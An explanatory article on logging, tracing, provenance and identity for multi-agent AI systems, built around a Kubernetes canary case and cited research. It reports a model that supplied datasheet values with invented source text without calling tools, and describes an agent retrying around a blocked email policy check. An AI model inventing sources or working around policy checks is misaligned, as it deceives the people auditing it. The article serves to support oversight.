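# Making the actions of AI agents inspectable: logging, attribution and traceable conflict resolution in multi-agent systems

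## What it means for an agent's action to be inspectable

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, together with its instructions and the software that runs it. The model requests an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model finishes or the software stops it. People use agents to write code, run servers, search documents and do office work, often with several working at once on the same files or systems. Someone may later need to find out which agent changed a file, what it had read beforehand, and whether another agent was changing it too. An agent's action is inspectable when an outsider can establish from records who took it, what information it was based on, under whose authority it was taken, where it came in the order of events, and what effect it had.

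A tool call is a structured request by which an agent reads or changes something outside its own context. The context is the text the model works from: its instructions, its earlier tool calls and their results, and what it has written so far. Shared state means the files, records, messages or live systems that more than one agent can read or change. An orchestrator is the program or agent that assigns work to other agents and combines their results. A sub-agent takes its work from another agent, and an outsider may not know that it exists. Chan, Ezell and colleagues pointed out in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that an agent could call copies of itself, and that nobody had a method for determining when one had done so. A trace is the linked record of one run, made up of timed steps called spans.

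### The canary case

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what can go wrong when two agents work on one live cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that runs applications across a group of machines. Each application has a deployment, which specifies the container image (the packaged program) to run and the number of copies, or replicas. A faulty rollout had left three deployments (geo, profile and reservation) on the wrong image. Agent A had to find every affected deployment and restore the correct image. The task came from AIOpsLab, Microsoft Research's benchmark of server incidents.

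Agent B had the separate job of preparing a canary release for geo. A canary is a test copy of a service that takes a small share of live traffic, so that a fault reaches few users before engineers notice it. B's instructions were to read geo's current image and create a deployment called geo-canary with the same image and zero replicas, ready for the next release window.

Times are measured from the faulty rollout. A lists the deployments, finds the three mismatches and limits its repair to those three. At 4.5 seconds, B reads geo's image, which is still the faulty one, and at 6.1 seconds it creates geo-canary from that image. The canary is not on A's list because A made the list before the canary existed. At 8.2 seconds, A restores the correct image on the three deployments, while B's context still holds the old value. A's closing check lists the new canary, but A judges it to be outside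 the incident it was asked to fix. Both agents report success.

The cluster now has a repaired geo and a canary of geo on the known-bad image. If A had run first and B second, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had run first, A's sweep would have found the canary as a fourth mismatch. Either way, the canary would have ended up on the correct image. Database engineers call a concurrent run serializable when its outcome matches that of running the same operations one after another in some order, so this run was not serializable. It also raised no alarm, because the canary had zero replicas and served nobody. The fault would have surfaced only when the release window sent live traffic to the canary.

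Two actions by different agents conflict when one changes something that the other reads or changes. Two incompatible answers to one question are also called a conflict. The canary run contains two conflicts of the first kind. A changed geo's image after B had read it, and B added a deployment to the set that A had already listed. Each agent kept relying on a stale read, a value that another agent had since changed. As Lyu and colleagues point out, the two agents never wrote to the same object, so giving each agent its own objects to change would not have helped. A version check when B created the canary would have passed, because A had not yet changed geo.

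### Five questions

Suppose an investigator arrives after the release window with the two success reports and the cluster's current settings. B's report that the canary mirrors geo was true of the image B read, and A's report that it repaired the three mismatches is also true. The settings show a canary whose image differs from geo's, so the obvious guess is that B copied the image wrongly, and the next is that A carelessly overlooked a deployment. Questioning the agents would not help much, because neither had the full sequence of events in its context. B was never told about the repair, and A saw the finished canary but not the read it was based on.

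The investigator needs to know what value B read, when B read it, the time of A's list, and whether A's repair came before or after the read and the list. The investigator also needs to know the identity of each agent and the task it was working under. The following five questions cover the case for one action, the creation of geo-canary.

| Question | Answer in the canary case |
|---|---|
| Who acted? | Agent B |
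| On what information? | geo's image as B read it at 4.5 seconds, when it was the faulty one |
| Under whose authority? | The instruction to prepare a canary release for geo, and whoever gave B that instruction |
| In what order? | After A listed the deployments and before A repaired geo |
| With what effect? | A new deployment with zero replicas on the faulty image |

Any of these answers can be missing from a log that looks complete. For example, if both agents sign in to the cluster with the same account, the cluster's own log will show the account but not which agent acted.

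Logs more often omit the information an action was based on. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Auditable Agents* that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so an auditor has to infer the dependencies. Their example is a log entry for a database call that omits the query and the returned data. The entry proves that a call took place, but nobody can reconstruct the call from it. An investigator needs the agent's read set, meaning the items it had read before it acted and the version of each.

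A confirmation in an agent's log does not necessarily show that the action was authorized. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email. Its agent emails an attachment to a press address after a confirmation in the chat interface, and the agent's log records that confirmation. However, the firm's written policy requires a permission that names the recipient and the attachment and that a signed-in person approved beforehand. The server that issues permissions has none for this email. If the server's log is complete, the agent acted outside the policy despite the confirmation in its own log. Delegation makes authorization harder to check. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent hands a task to a second, which runs a third-party add-on that fetches sensitive data. A log of the second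 agent's call alone does not show that the first agent started the chain.

The order of actions matters within one agent's work as well as between agents. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and then tries to send an email, which a policy check blocks. A person approves a reworded version, and the agent sends it. Without a record of the blocked attempt and the approval, an auditor cannot distinguish a clean run from one in which the agent kept retrying to get around a rule.

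The text of a tool call is a poor guide to its effects. Lyu and colleagues note that one command to a Kubernetes cluster can trigger further changes that its arguments don't name. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway provides the evidence of delivery by computing its own fingerprint of each attachment, so the investigator doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what was sent.

Nian and colleagues list five questions that largely overlap with the ones here: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Their list includes policy because it is built around an audit that ends in a verdict of comply or violate. The canary case involves no policy violation, and explaining it depends on what B had read and when, so information and order have their own questions here. Trustworthy evidence is a condition on all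 five answers. One of their formal results also applies: if a rule depends on a field that no relevant step in the record contains, nobody can tell from the record whether the agent kept the rule, however many events the log holds. In the canary case, a log with thousands of entries but no value for B's read at 4.5 seconds would leave investigators guessing at the cause.

### Observability, monitoring and interpretability

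Observability here means the ability to infer what a system did from its records. The word comes from control theory. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, Kalman called a system completely observable when measurements of its output over a finite time are enough to determine its internal state. IEEE dates this idea to 1960. Bryan Cantrill of Sun Microsystems applied the word to software in 2006. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, published in ACM Queue, he argued that running software has no physical appearance and that engineers can see it only by modifying it.

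Software engineers have since settled on a common vocabulary for these records. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source project, defines a log as a timestamped message, a span as one unit of work with a name, times and other details, and a trace as the record of a single request across all its spans. For agents, a span usually covers one model call or one tool call. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around agents, adds memory reads and writes and decision branches to the list of things to log, along with links from each action to its causes.

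A system can be observable enough for its operators but not for an outside investigator. An operator wants to know why a run was slow or crashed. Nian and colleagues describe a dashboard that records prompts and tool names but omits approvals, the identity of the caller and any protection against tampering. It may be adequate for debugging, but it does not establish who acted or under whose authority.

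Live monitoring means watching a run as it happens in order to intervene. Chan and colleagues treat it as a separate measure from activity logs and agent identifiers. The canary case shows why one cannot replace another. Every read returned the true state of the cluster at that moment, and every write relied on a premise that still held, so a monitor that followed either agent alone would have had no step to flag. A monitor that followed both might have done better, but only by keeping a record of B's read until A's repair arrived.

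Interpretability is the study of a model's internals, such as its activations. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) assigns it a separate layer because it requires access to those internals, whereas an outsider can follow tool calls and outputs. *AgentSight* (2025), which presents a tool for tracing agents at the operating-system level, makes the related criticism that research on a model's reasoning mostly concerns the model and does not connect that reasoning to its effects on the machine. Even a perfect account of the computation by which B chose the image for the canary would end at 6.1 seconds, so it would not cover A's repair two seconds later.

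Policy documents make similar distinctions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents and lists auditability, traceable identity, runtime assurance and legibility separately.

### Attribution and responsibility

Action attribution identifies which agent took a given action. In the canary case, this is simple once the records include the agents' names, because B created the canary and A repaired the three deployments. Failure attribution identifies which agent and which step caused a run to fail. This step is called the decisive step, and it is usually the earliest one whose correction would have prevented the failure.

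An investigator who knows who created the canary must still determine who caused the failure. One candidate cause is B's read at 4.5 seconds, since a later read would have returned the repaired image, but the read was accurate and B had no reason to wait. Another candidate is whoever launched both agents on one cluster without setting an order between them. Lyu and colleagues attribute the failure to the interleaving and hold that neither agent erred and that no stronger model would have acted differently. This is convincing for B but less clear for A, because A's task was to repair every affected deployment and its closing check listed the canary. Whether A misjudged depends on whether "affected" included a deployment created after the rollout. To decide that, an investigator would need A's exact instructions and whatever the closing check returned about the canary's image.

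Moral and legal responsibility are separate questions. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) approaches them through the common law of agency, the rules for cases where one party acts on behalf of another. He imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform, and asks which platforms the agent may use, whether it may delegate to other agents, and who should be liable when harm occurs. Records supply facts for such judgments. They can show that B acted on a certain person's instruction, but a court would still have to decide what that person owed to the people the canary harmed. Similarly, Zhao notes that a logged confirmation shows that someone used the account to confirm, but not what the user understood or intended.

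Article 12 of the EU AI Act nonetheless requires that high-risk AI systems allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, starting on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. As Zhao notes, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

### Silent and attributable resolution

Conflicts between agents usually get resolved somehow, even if nobody chose the method. A resolution is silent when it leaves no record that there was a conflict. For example, suppose two people edit a shared shopping list on their phones while offline. The app keeps whichever version reaches it last, so the other person's additions are lost. The list still looks normal, and the person in the shop has no way to tell that anything is missing.

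Attributable resolution means settling a conflict and recording the competing actions, who took them, the rule or person that decided, and the outcome. For example, suppose two teams book the same meeting room for ten o'clock. The receptionist leaves both names in the book, notes that the earlier booking wins, initials the note and writes down the other team's new room. The losing team may think the rule is unfair, but they can see which rule was applied and whom to complain to.

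The canary run ended in silent resolution. The cluster accepted both agents' writes and kept no record that A had replaced the value B's canary was based on. An attributable resolution would have recorded B's read of geo and the canary built from it, A's repair, the rule that a canary must match the live service, and a correction of the canary's image, with the name of whoever made it. CoAgent, the system Lyu and colleagues built, gets as far as the correction by notifying B that the image has changed.

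## Recording what each agent saw and did

Agent B's context held the image it read, but that context may no longer exist by the time anyone investigates the faulty canary. The software around the agents therefore has to record such values during the run.

### Building a trace

A trace begins with an identifier for the run. The usual format comes from W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a specification by the organization that sets standards for the web. The identifier is a 16-byte number, written as 32 hexadecimal digits. The first program to handle a task generates it, and every later record of the run repeats it. When one program calls another over the web, it adds a header named traceparent to the request, for example:

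`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first two digits give the version of the format. The next 32 identify the run, and the 16 after that identify the caller's step. The last two hold flags, and the only flag in this version indicates that the caller may have recorded the step. A program that traces its own work keeps the run's identifier, replaces the caller's step identifier with its own, and sends the result with every call it makes. An investigator can then collect all the records with one run identifier and use the step identifiers to work out who called whom.

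The chain breaks wherever a program fails to pass the identifier on. This happens easily with agents, because the standard defines a header for web requests and many handoffs between agents are not web requests. An orchestrator may start a sub-agent as a separate program, put a task in a queue or leave instructions in a shared file. Its developers must then pass the identifier another way, such as in an environment variable (a setting that a program inherits from the one that started it) or an extra field in the queued message. If they don't, the sub-agent's work looks like an unrelated run. Any program can also copy the identifier, so an agent's identity needs separate evidence.

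Within a run, the software opens a span whenever a model call, a tool call or a delegation starts, and closes it when that step ends. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) points out that if the span for a retried call covers only the last attempt, a request that the provider first rejected looks like one fast call. Each attempt at a tool call that changes something should also have its own record, because a request that timed out may still have taken effect.

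In the span for each model call, the software should store the instructions, everything else in the model's context, the output and the exact model version. The version should come from the provider's response, because the name in the request can be a general label. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives "gpt-4" as an example of a requested model and "gpt-4-0613" as an example of the one that responded. For a tool call, the software should store the arguments, the result and whether the call succeeded. For a delegation, it should store the task both as the orchestrator sent it and as the sub-agent received it, since the two can differ if the software shortens messages on the way.

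Honeycomb, which sells tracing software, has two further rules for systems with several agents. Each agent has its own name, rather than inheriting its parent's. The calling agent records the delegation, so a record of the handoff exists even if the sub-agent never starts.

The table shows one run, adapted from an example in Sentry's *Debugging multi-agent AI*. An orchestrator called the Research Director assigns a web search to one sub-agent and a database analysis to another, then combines their reports. A span's parent is the span that called it.

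| Span | Parent | Step | Contents to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Web server receives a request | The user's question |
| 2 | 1 | Start Research Director | The Director's instructions and version |
| 3 | 2 | Model call: plan the work | Full context, plan |
| 4 | 2 | Tool call: delegate research | Task as sent |
| 5 | 4 | Start Web Research Agent | Task as received, instructions, version |
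| 6 | 5 | Model call: choose a search | Full context, requested search |
| 7 | 5 | Tool call: web search | Search terms, results |
| 8 | 5 | Model call: summarize | Full context, report |
| 9 | 2 | Tool call: delegate analysis | Task as sent |
| 10 | 9 | Start Data Analysis Agent | Task as received, instructions, version |
| 11 | 10 | Model call: choose a query | Full context, requested query |
| 12 | 10 | Tool call: query database | Query, rows returned |
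| 13 | 10 | Model call: summarize | Full context, report |
| 14 | 2 | Model call: combine the reports | Full context, final answer |

Suppose the final answer contains a wrong sales figure. The context of span 14 shows whether the figure was already in one of the reports or whether the Director's model introduced it while combining them. If it was in the analysis report, span 12 shows whether the database returned it. If the database returned a correct answer to the wrong question, spans 9 and 10 show whether the Director assigned the wrong task or the handoff garbled it. Sentry notes that handoff bugs are the hardest to find because they look like bugs in the receiving agent. If the contents of the spans were not stored, the same table would show only fourteen successful steps.

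### Shared names for the fields

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI standardize the names of these spans and fields so that tools from different companies can read the same trace. A delegation is an `invoke_agent` span, a tool call is `execute_tool`, and an ordinary model call is `chat`. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, adds that the conventions cover the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, and how Trace Context identifiers pass through it. The agent's name, identifier and version all have fields, but OpenTelemetry requires them only where they are available, so a trace can follow the conventions without naming the agent.

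The default settings also leave out most of the contents in the table. Holloran explains that prompts, outputs, system instructions and tool-call arguments are opt-in, and the setting that controls them defaults to `NO_CONTENT`. This default is sensible because prompts often contain personal data and can exceed the storage system's size limits, and a tracing company probably has looser access controls than the database the data came from. But a default trace of agent B would show that B called a tool at 4.5 seconds, but not that the call returned the faulty image. One compromise is to keep the full text in a separate store with restricted access and put a reference to it on the span.

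Trace Context is the more settled of the two standards. It has been a W3C Recommendation, meaning a finished web standard, since 2020, and W3C (2024) published a candidate draft of a second version in March of that year. OpenTelemetry as a whole is also mature. In May, CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) declared it ready for widespread production use. Its generative AI conventions are unfinished, however. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and Wang found no official release there by 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran reported that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", so the names can still change.

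OpenTelemetry's conventions have already changed several times. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that holds the model's provider and a new format for chat histories. OpenTelemetry advises existing software to keep using its old version of the conventions unless the user opts in to the new one, so a single system may produce traces in both versions. An investigator who searches old traces for a current field name could wrongly conclude that an agent never acted. Storing the version of the conventions with each trace prevents this mistake.

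Even fields with the same name can hold different quantities. Holloran gives the example of input token counts, where tokens are the word fragments that a model processes. OpenAI's count includes text reused from a cache and Anthropic's does not, so a developer who copies both into one field cannot directly compare the figures.

### What a tree of spans leaves out

A trace tree shows which span called which, but information often takes a different route. Sentry's article describes a system in which an Advocate argues for a technical proposal, a Skeptic argues against it, and a Synthesizer reads both briefs and writes a balanced analysis. The analyses kept leaning to one side. The Advocate's searches each returned three or four solid data points, while the Skeptic's search terms matched the data poorly and returned one generic result. The Synthesizer then gave more weight to the better-sourced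 brief. Every span had the status "ok", and the developer found the cause only by reading the tool outputs at each step of the trace.

OpenTelemetry lets a span carry links to spans other than its parent. Links from the Synthesizer to the two briefs would have shortened the search, but they would connect whole steps rather than particular claims. The canary case is worse because Agents A and B worked on separate tasks, so they would normally have separate traces with different run identifiers. The only signs that the two traces were related would be the name geo and the clock times.

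A provenance graph records what each thing came from. W3C published PROV-DM, a general model for such graphs, in 2013. Its nodes are entities, such as files, settings or documents; activities, which use and produce entities; and agents, which are the people, organizations or software responsible for the activities. Arrows between the nodes show, for example, that an activity used an entity or that one entity derives from another.

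In the canary case, geo's setting with the faulty image and its setting with the repaired image would be two separate entities. B's activity used the first to produce geo-canary, and A's activity replaced the first with the second. An investigator could start from geo-canary, follow the arrow back to the setting it derives from, and see that A replaced that setting about two seconds after B copied it. This path connects the two runs because both agents' activities involved the same entity, but it exists only if the software recorded which version of the setting B read.

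*PROV-AGENT*, by Souza and colleagues (2025), extends the W3C model to AI agents. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 works in this area and proposed a graph with nine types of relation between the steps of a run and the documents, tool outputs, memory items and claims that pass through them. They distinguish what influenced an action or claim from what supports it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for it, and a sentence can derive from a document that does not support it. They call the second case an attributable hallucination. If a record shows only that content flowed from a source to a claim, their framework marks the connection as a candidate and leaves open whether the source supports the claim.

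The hard part of building a provenance graph is deciding which links to draw. Software can record exactly what entered a model's context, but not which item in that context shaped a given sentence. Linking the sentence to everything in the context will include the true source among many irrelevant ones. Asking the model which sources it used gives a shorter list that may be wrong. It is therefore useful to record how each link was established, which Wang and colleagues treat as an attribute of the graph. They found no benchmark that tests the whole chain of provenance, although their search followed citations from fifteen starting works and could have missed some.

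### Where to capture the record

Developers can collect this information at four places.

| Place | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | Stated reasons and plans | Anything the model leaves out or invents |
| The agent framework | Agent names, instructions, delegations, tool arguments and results | Effects inside a tool, and calls that bypass the framework |
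| A proxy in front of the model or tools | The exact text of requests and responses | Local steps that never reach the proxy, and sometimes the agent's name |
| The operating system | Programs started, files opened and network connections made | The agent and task behind an action, and effects on other machines |

In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) describe an agent that falsely reported its own work. At the chipmaker Infineon, they tested agents that look up values in the datasheets of electronic components. The open-weights model Qwen passed the accuracy check on every claim without opening a datasheet. A setting intended to force well-formed answers had prevented it from calling tools, but it still supplied the correct values, along with invented source text. Only the empty log of tool calls showed that it had not opened a datasheet.

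Ye and Lin then wrote two rules that check only which tools an agent called. The rules raised no false alarms on 207 sound extractions and caught all 50 planted faults, but they had planted exactly the faults that the rules were written to detect. An agent that opened the datasheet but misread it would pass both rules.

Recording in the framework avoids this problem, because the framework carries out the tool calls itself. In the canary case, the framework would have had B's name, B's instructions and the image that the read returned. The drawback is that each framework needs its own instrumentation. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), engineers have to find places in the framework's code to attach it, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes.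 The project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

A proxy requires less work. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a product that logs every model call and MCP tool call sent through it. Developers only have to point their agents at its address. The log includes the identity behind each tool call and whether the call succeeded, failed or broke a policy, so it would preserve the blocked email attempt in the example from Nian and colleagues. However, Wang, writing for a company that also sells a gateway, says a gateway alone does not produce a complete agent trace. It misses planning, retrieval and tools that run on the agent's side, and any call that bypasses it.

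The operating system is the best place to find out what a command did. If an agent runs a clean-up script, the framework records the command, but the operating system can record each file that the script deletes. On Linux, a technology called eBPF lets small programs watch this activity from inside the kernel, the core of the system. OpenTelemetry's eBPF tool, which reached version 1.0 in 2026, needs no changes to the application's code, and OpenTelemetry has added a feature that extracts message contents from calls to Anthropic's Claude. In the documentation, however, OpenTelemetry advises developers to use other instrumentation for application-specific attributes, which it says the tool cannot derive automatically. An agent's role and task are such attributes. If two agents run inside one program, their actions may look the same from the kernel.

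These sources work best together, provided that the same run identifier reaches all of them. For example, if an agent already has a trace, Snowflake's gateway places its own spans under the agent's. The connection is less reliable when agents start other programs, and in 2026 OpenTelemetry was still asking for help to stabilize how identifiers are passed through environment variables.

### TraceElephant

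*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder it is to diagnose a failure when the trace lacks the agents' inputs. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, contains the 220 failures from 380 runs of three systems. Of these, 85 come from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, and 91 from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists. Both systems answered questions that required web research. The other 44 come from SWE-agent, a single agent that repairs software. The benchmark treats its planning and tool-using parts as separate components.

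Each trace includes metadata about the whole run: the task, the system's name, its agents with their prompts and tools, and its design and code. Each step includes its step number, the agent's name and identifier, the complete input to the agent, and the agent's output. Tool calls also include the tool's name, its arguments, its result and whether the call succeeded. The benchmark also includes the runnable system so that others can replay a run.

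Chen and colleagues captured all this with a proxy between the agents and the model. The systems needed no changes, but the researchers had to recover the agents' names by matching text patterns, such as "Planner:" at the start of a message. This was enough for three known systems, but it would be weak evidence of identity in a dispute, since any agent can write that word.

Three experienced developers used full traces to identify the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, defined as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a checking agent missed an earlier mistake it should have caught, the checker's step counted as the decisive one. The developers first judged independently and did not always agree. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

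The researchers then had a language model diagnose the same failures, with and without parts of the record. The model, GPT-4o by default, could look up individual steps as needed. The table shows the share of its answers that matched the developers' labels.

| Record available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
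| Neither metadata nor inputs | 0.54 | 0.17 |

According to the paper's abstract, full traces improve accuracy by up to 76%. That is the relative gain for finding the step, where accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.30, or 13 percentage points. The paper also calls the 76% a drop in one place, but a fall from 0.30 to 0.17 is about 43%. For finding the agent, the relative gain is 22%, or 12 percentage points.

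Losing the inputs accounts for most of the decline in step accuracy. An investigator needs an agent's input as well as its output to tell whether it made a mistake or correctly followed bad information. A second method, which gave the model the whole trace at once, showed the same pattern, with step accuracy falling from 0.28 to 0.16. Chen and colleagues also examined 184 failures from an earlier benchmark that stored only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better on every row of the table, but they would still have to guess at unrecorded instructions.

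Replay improved accuracy slightly. When the researchers reran the system from a suspected step with a corrected input and watched the next three steps, step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3% and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. Knowing the right answer to the task helped somewhat more. Without the answer or replay, step accuracy was 26.1%.

Early mistakes were also harder to find. In Magentic-One, the model identified the decisive step in 8% of cases when it fell in the first third of the run, compared with 52% when it fell in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early mistake, such as dividing the task badly, may become visible only when later steps fail. A team that deletes the oldest steps to save space would therefore lose evidence of the failures that are hardest to diagnose.

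TraceElephant does not cover failures like the canary, because its definition of a run allows only one component to act at a time. Its step numbers order the actions within a run. A and B would have had separate runs, each with its own numbering, so a reader could not tell from the numbers whether B read geo's image before or after A repaired it.

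## Linking each action to the agent that took it

The software that runs an agent can put the agent's name on every span, but the cluster, database or mail server that agents act on still logs all their actions under one name if they share an account. An investigator could try to match that log to the agents' traces by timestamp, but this becomes guesswork when several agents make similar calls within a second.

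Shared accounts are common because they are quick to set up. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how they arise. People give an agent their own login. Developers run an agent on their own computers, where it inherits their account and all of its permissions. Teams give an agent an API key, a fixed string that a service accepts in place of a login. Anyone with a copy of the key can make the same calls, so the key does not identify who made them. People often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. When an agent uses a borrowed login, its actions appear in the log under the name of a person who may not have known about them.

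### What counts as one agent

Before naming its agents, a team has to decide when two runs involve the same agent. The model's name isn't specific enough, because two agents can run on the same model. Chan and colleagues, who proposed agent identifiers in January 2024, distinguished the underlying system from the instance a user receives, because two instances of one system can have different tools and instructions. But if every instance had a new name with no link to the others, it would be hard to see that the same faulty instructions had caused errors in different instances.

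One solution is a stable name for the agent's role, with the other details in separate fields.

| Field | Example | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|---|
| Role | canary-preparer | What else this agent has done in other runs |
| Model version | The exact version in the provider's response | Whether a model update came before the trouble |
| Instructions version | Revision 12 | Whether someone had changed the agent's instructions |
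| Instance | A new number at every start | Which of several copies acted |

If the software restarts an agent after a crash, the new copy may lack the old one's context, so it should count as a new instance, with a reference to the one it replaced.

Chan and colleagues used the term "agent card" for the information attached to an agent's identifier. The card could list the agent's goals and tools, the people and companies behind it, and whether a user or another agent had started it. In their example, a regulator hears of an agent running financial scams, looks up the identifier on a transaction, and asks the deployer (the company that runs the agent) to investigate or shut it down. They left open which outputs should carry an identifier, who should see it, and whether it should identify a particular agent or only show that some agent took part. The scheme depended mainly on deployers, who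 already handle an agent's inputs and outputs. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware has no such intermediary. Anyone investigating months later would also need dated copies of the card, because the instructions that define an agent's role change over time.

### Issuing an identifier

Any program can write a name into a request, so an agent's name needs a credential that ties it to a cryptographic key. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this with existing technology. The draft, by engineers from OpenAI, AWS, Okta and three other companies, treats an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running program that other systems have to identify.

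When the agent starts, an issuing service collects facts about the program and the machine it runs on, and checks them against the organization's policy. If they pass, the service gives the agent a short-lived credential that binds a key to the agent's identifier. In SPIFFE, a widely used framework for this, an identifier looks like a web address, such as `spiffe://example.com/data-analysis-agent`. The agent uses its key to prove its identity, either when it opens a connection or by signing individual messages. Signing is safer when a proxy sits between the agent and the receiving system, because the proxy may end the agent's connection and open its own, and the receiving system would then see the proxy's identity instead of the agent's.

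Kasselman and colleagues add that the language model must never have access to the credential, since hostile text in its context could cause the model to reveal it. The software around the model holds the credential instead.

The scheme requires each agent to have exactly one identifier, but a single workload can contain several agents. For example, an orchestrator may run four sub-agents inside one program. If the issuing service identifies only the program, all four share a name, and the log can't show which of the four took an action. The team then has to run them as separate workloads or have the program label each sub-agent's calls, which is weaker evidence because it depends on the program labeling them correctly.

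### From a person to a database

A workload credential identifies the agent but not the person it works for. Most systems identify that person through OAuth 2.0, a framework that lets a program use someone's account without their password. An authorization server records the person's approval and issues a token, a short string that the program sends with each request. In the tokens that Kasselman and colleagues describe, the `client_id` field names the agent and the `sub` (subject) field names the person.

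OAuth token exchange, an extension published in 2020, handles longer chains of agents. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) explains the procedure. An agent first obtains a token for the user, then trades it for a second token that the target system will accept. The server that issues the second token copies the user's name into it and adds the agent's name in a field called `act`, for actor. Each further agent in the chain adds another nested `act` field.

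Suppose a manager called Dana asked the question in the earlier example, where a Research Director delegated a database analysis to a Data Analysis Agent.

1. Dana signs in and approves the Director's access to sales data. The authorization server gives the Director a token with Dana as the subject.
2. The Director exchanges it for a token that the Data Analysis Agent will accept. This one names Dana as the subject and the Director as the actor.
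3. The Data Analysis Agent proves its own identity to the authorization server and exchanges that token for one that the database will accept.
4. The database checks the server's signature on the token, runs the query and logs the names.

The main fields of the last token would look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "sales-database",
  "scope": "sales:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "data-analysis-agent",
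    "act": { "sub": "research-director" }
  }
}
```

The `aud` (audience) field names the system that should accept the token, and `scope` lists what the holder may do. The outermost `act` identifies the agent making the call, and the `act` nested inside it identifies the agent that delegated the work. The table compares the resulting logs with those from a system where both agents share one key, `reports-key`.

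| Log | With delegated tokens | With one shared key |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization server | dana approved sales:read for research-director | No entry |
| Authorization server | research-director, for dana, got a token for data-analysis-agent | No entry |
| Data Analysis Agent | Task from research-director, for dana | Task from reports-key |
| Authorization server | data-analysis-agent, via research-director, for dana, got a token for sales-database | No entry |
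| Sales database | Query by data-analysis-agent, via research-director, for dana | Query by reports-key |

Each entry should also include the run identifier and the agent's instance number, so an investigator can find the matching span. The entries should leave out the tokens themselves, because a thief could use a token found in a log. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging a token's identifier or fingerprint instead.

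The chain is accurate only if every agent makes the exchange. If the Data Analysis Agent passed on a token that the Director had obtained for the database, the log would show the Director running the query. Kasselman and colleagues warn against tools forwarding tokens in this way, mainly because the tokens could be stolen, but forwarding also damages attribution.

Under the draft, a click in a chat window is not enough to authorize an action. The agent should refer the request to the authorization server, which can send a notification to the person's phone and keep its own record of the answer. In Zhao's example of the emailed attachment, that record would show whether anyone with a signed-in account had approved the email. But NIST warns that people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" by reflex.

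### What the chain leaves open

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes two functions a token can serve. Identity binding establishes who acts on whose behalf, and delegation limits the authority each agent receives.

 

Nested `act` fields record the chain of delegation, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording a chain does not narrow anyone's permissions along the way. Dana's log could show a perfect chain while the Data Analysis Agent held far more access than its task required. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. For example, a token that allows an agent to read documents and send email does not stop it from emailing a confidential document to an outsider.

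Recent papers disagree about how much of the tracing problem remains. Token exchange can represent a chain of delegations between agents, so *AIP* (2026) overstates the gap when it claims that no mechanism records such delegations for audit. It proposes a new kind of token to record them. *AI Identity* (2026) makes the narrower claim that no production-ready standard lets every server along a chain trace it back to the person. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* describes a complete trail, but only for calls that reach one company's gateway with tokens from its own sign-on server. These accounts are compatible if the remaining difficulty is mostly in tracing actions between organizations, where no single server issues all the tokens. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body,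 addresses that case.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, found only two papers on identity and delegation. One of them showed formally that a single unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification for every agent after it.

### Standards in late 2026

OAuth 2.0 and token exchange are finished standards, but the rules for applying them to agents are still drafts. The IETF's working group on workload identity has adopted one such draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, and is developing it under a new name. The text can still change, and several of the specifications it builds on are also drafts.

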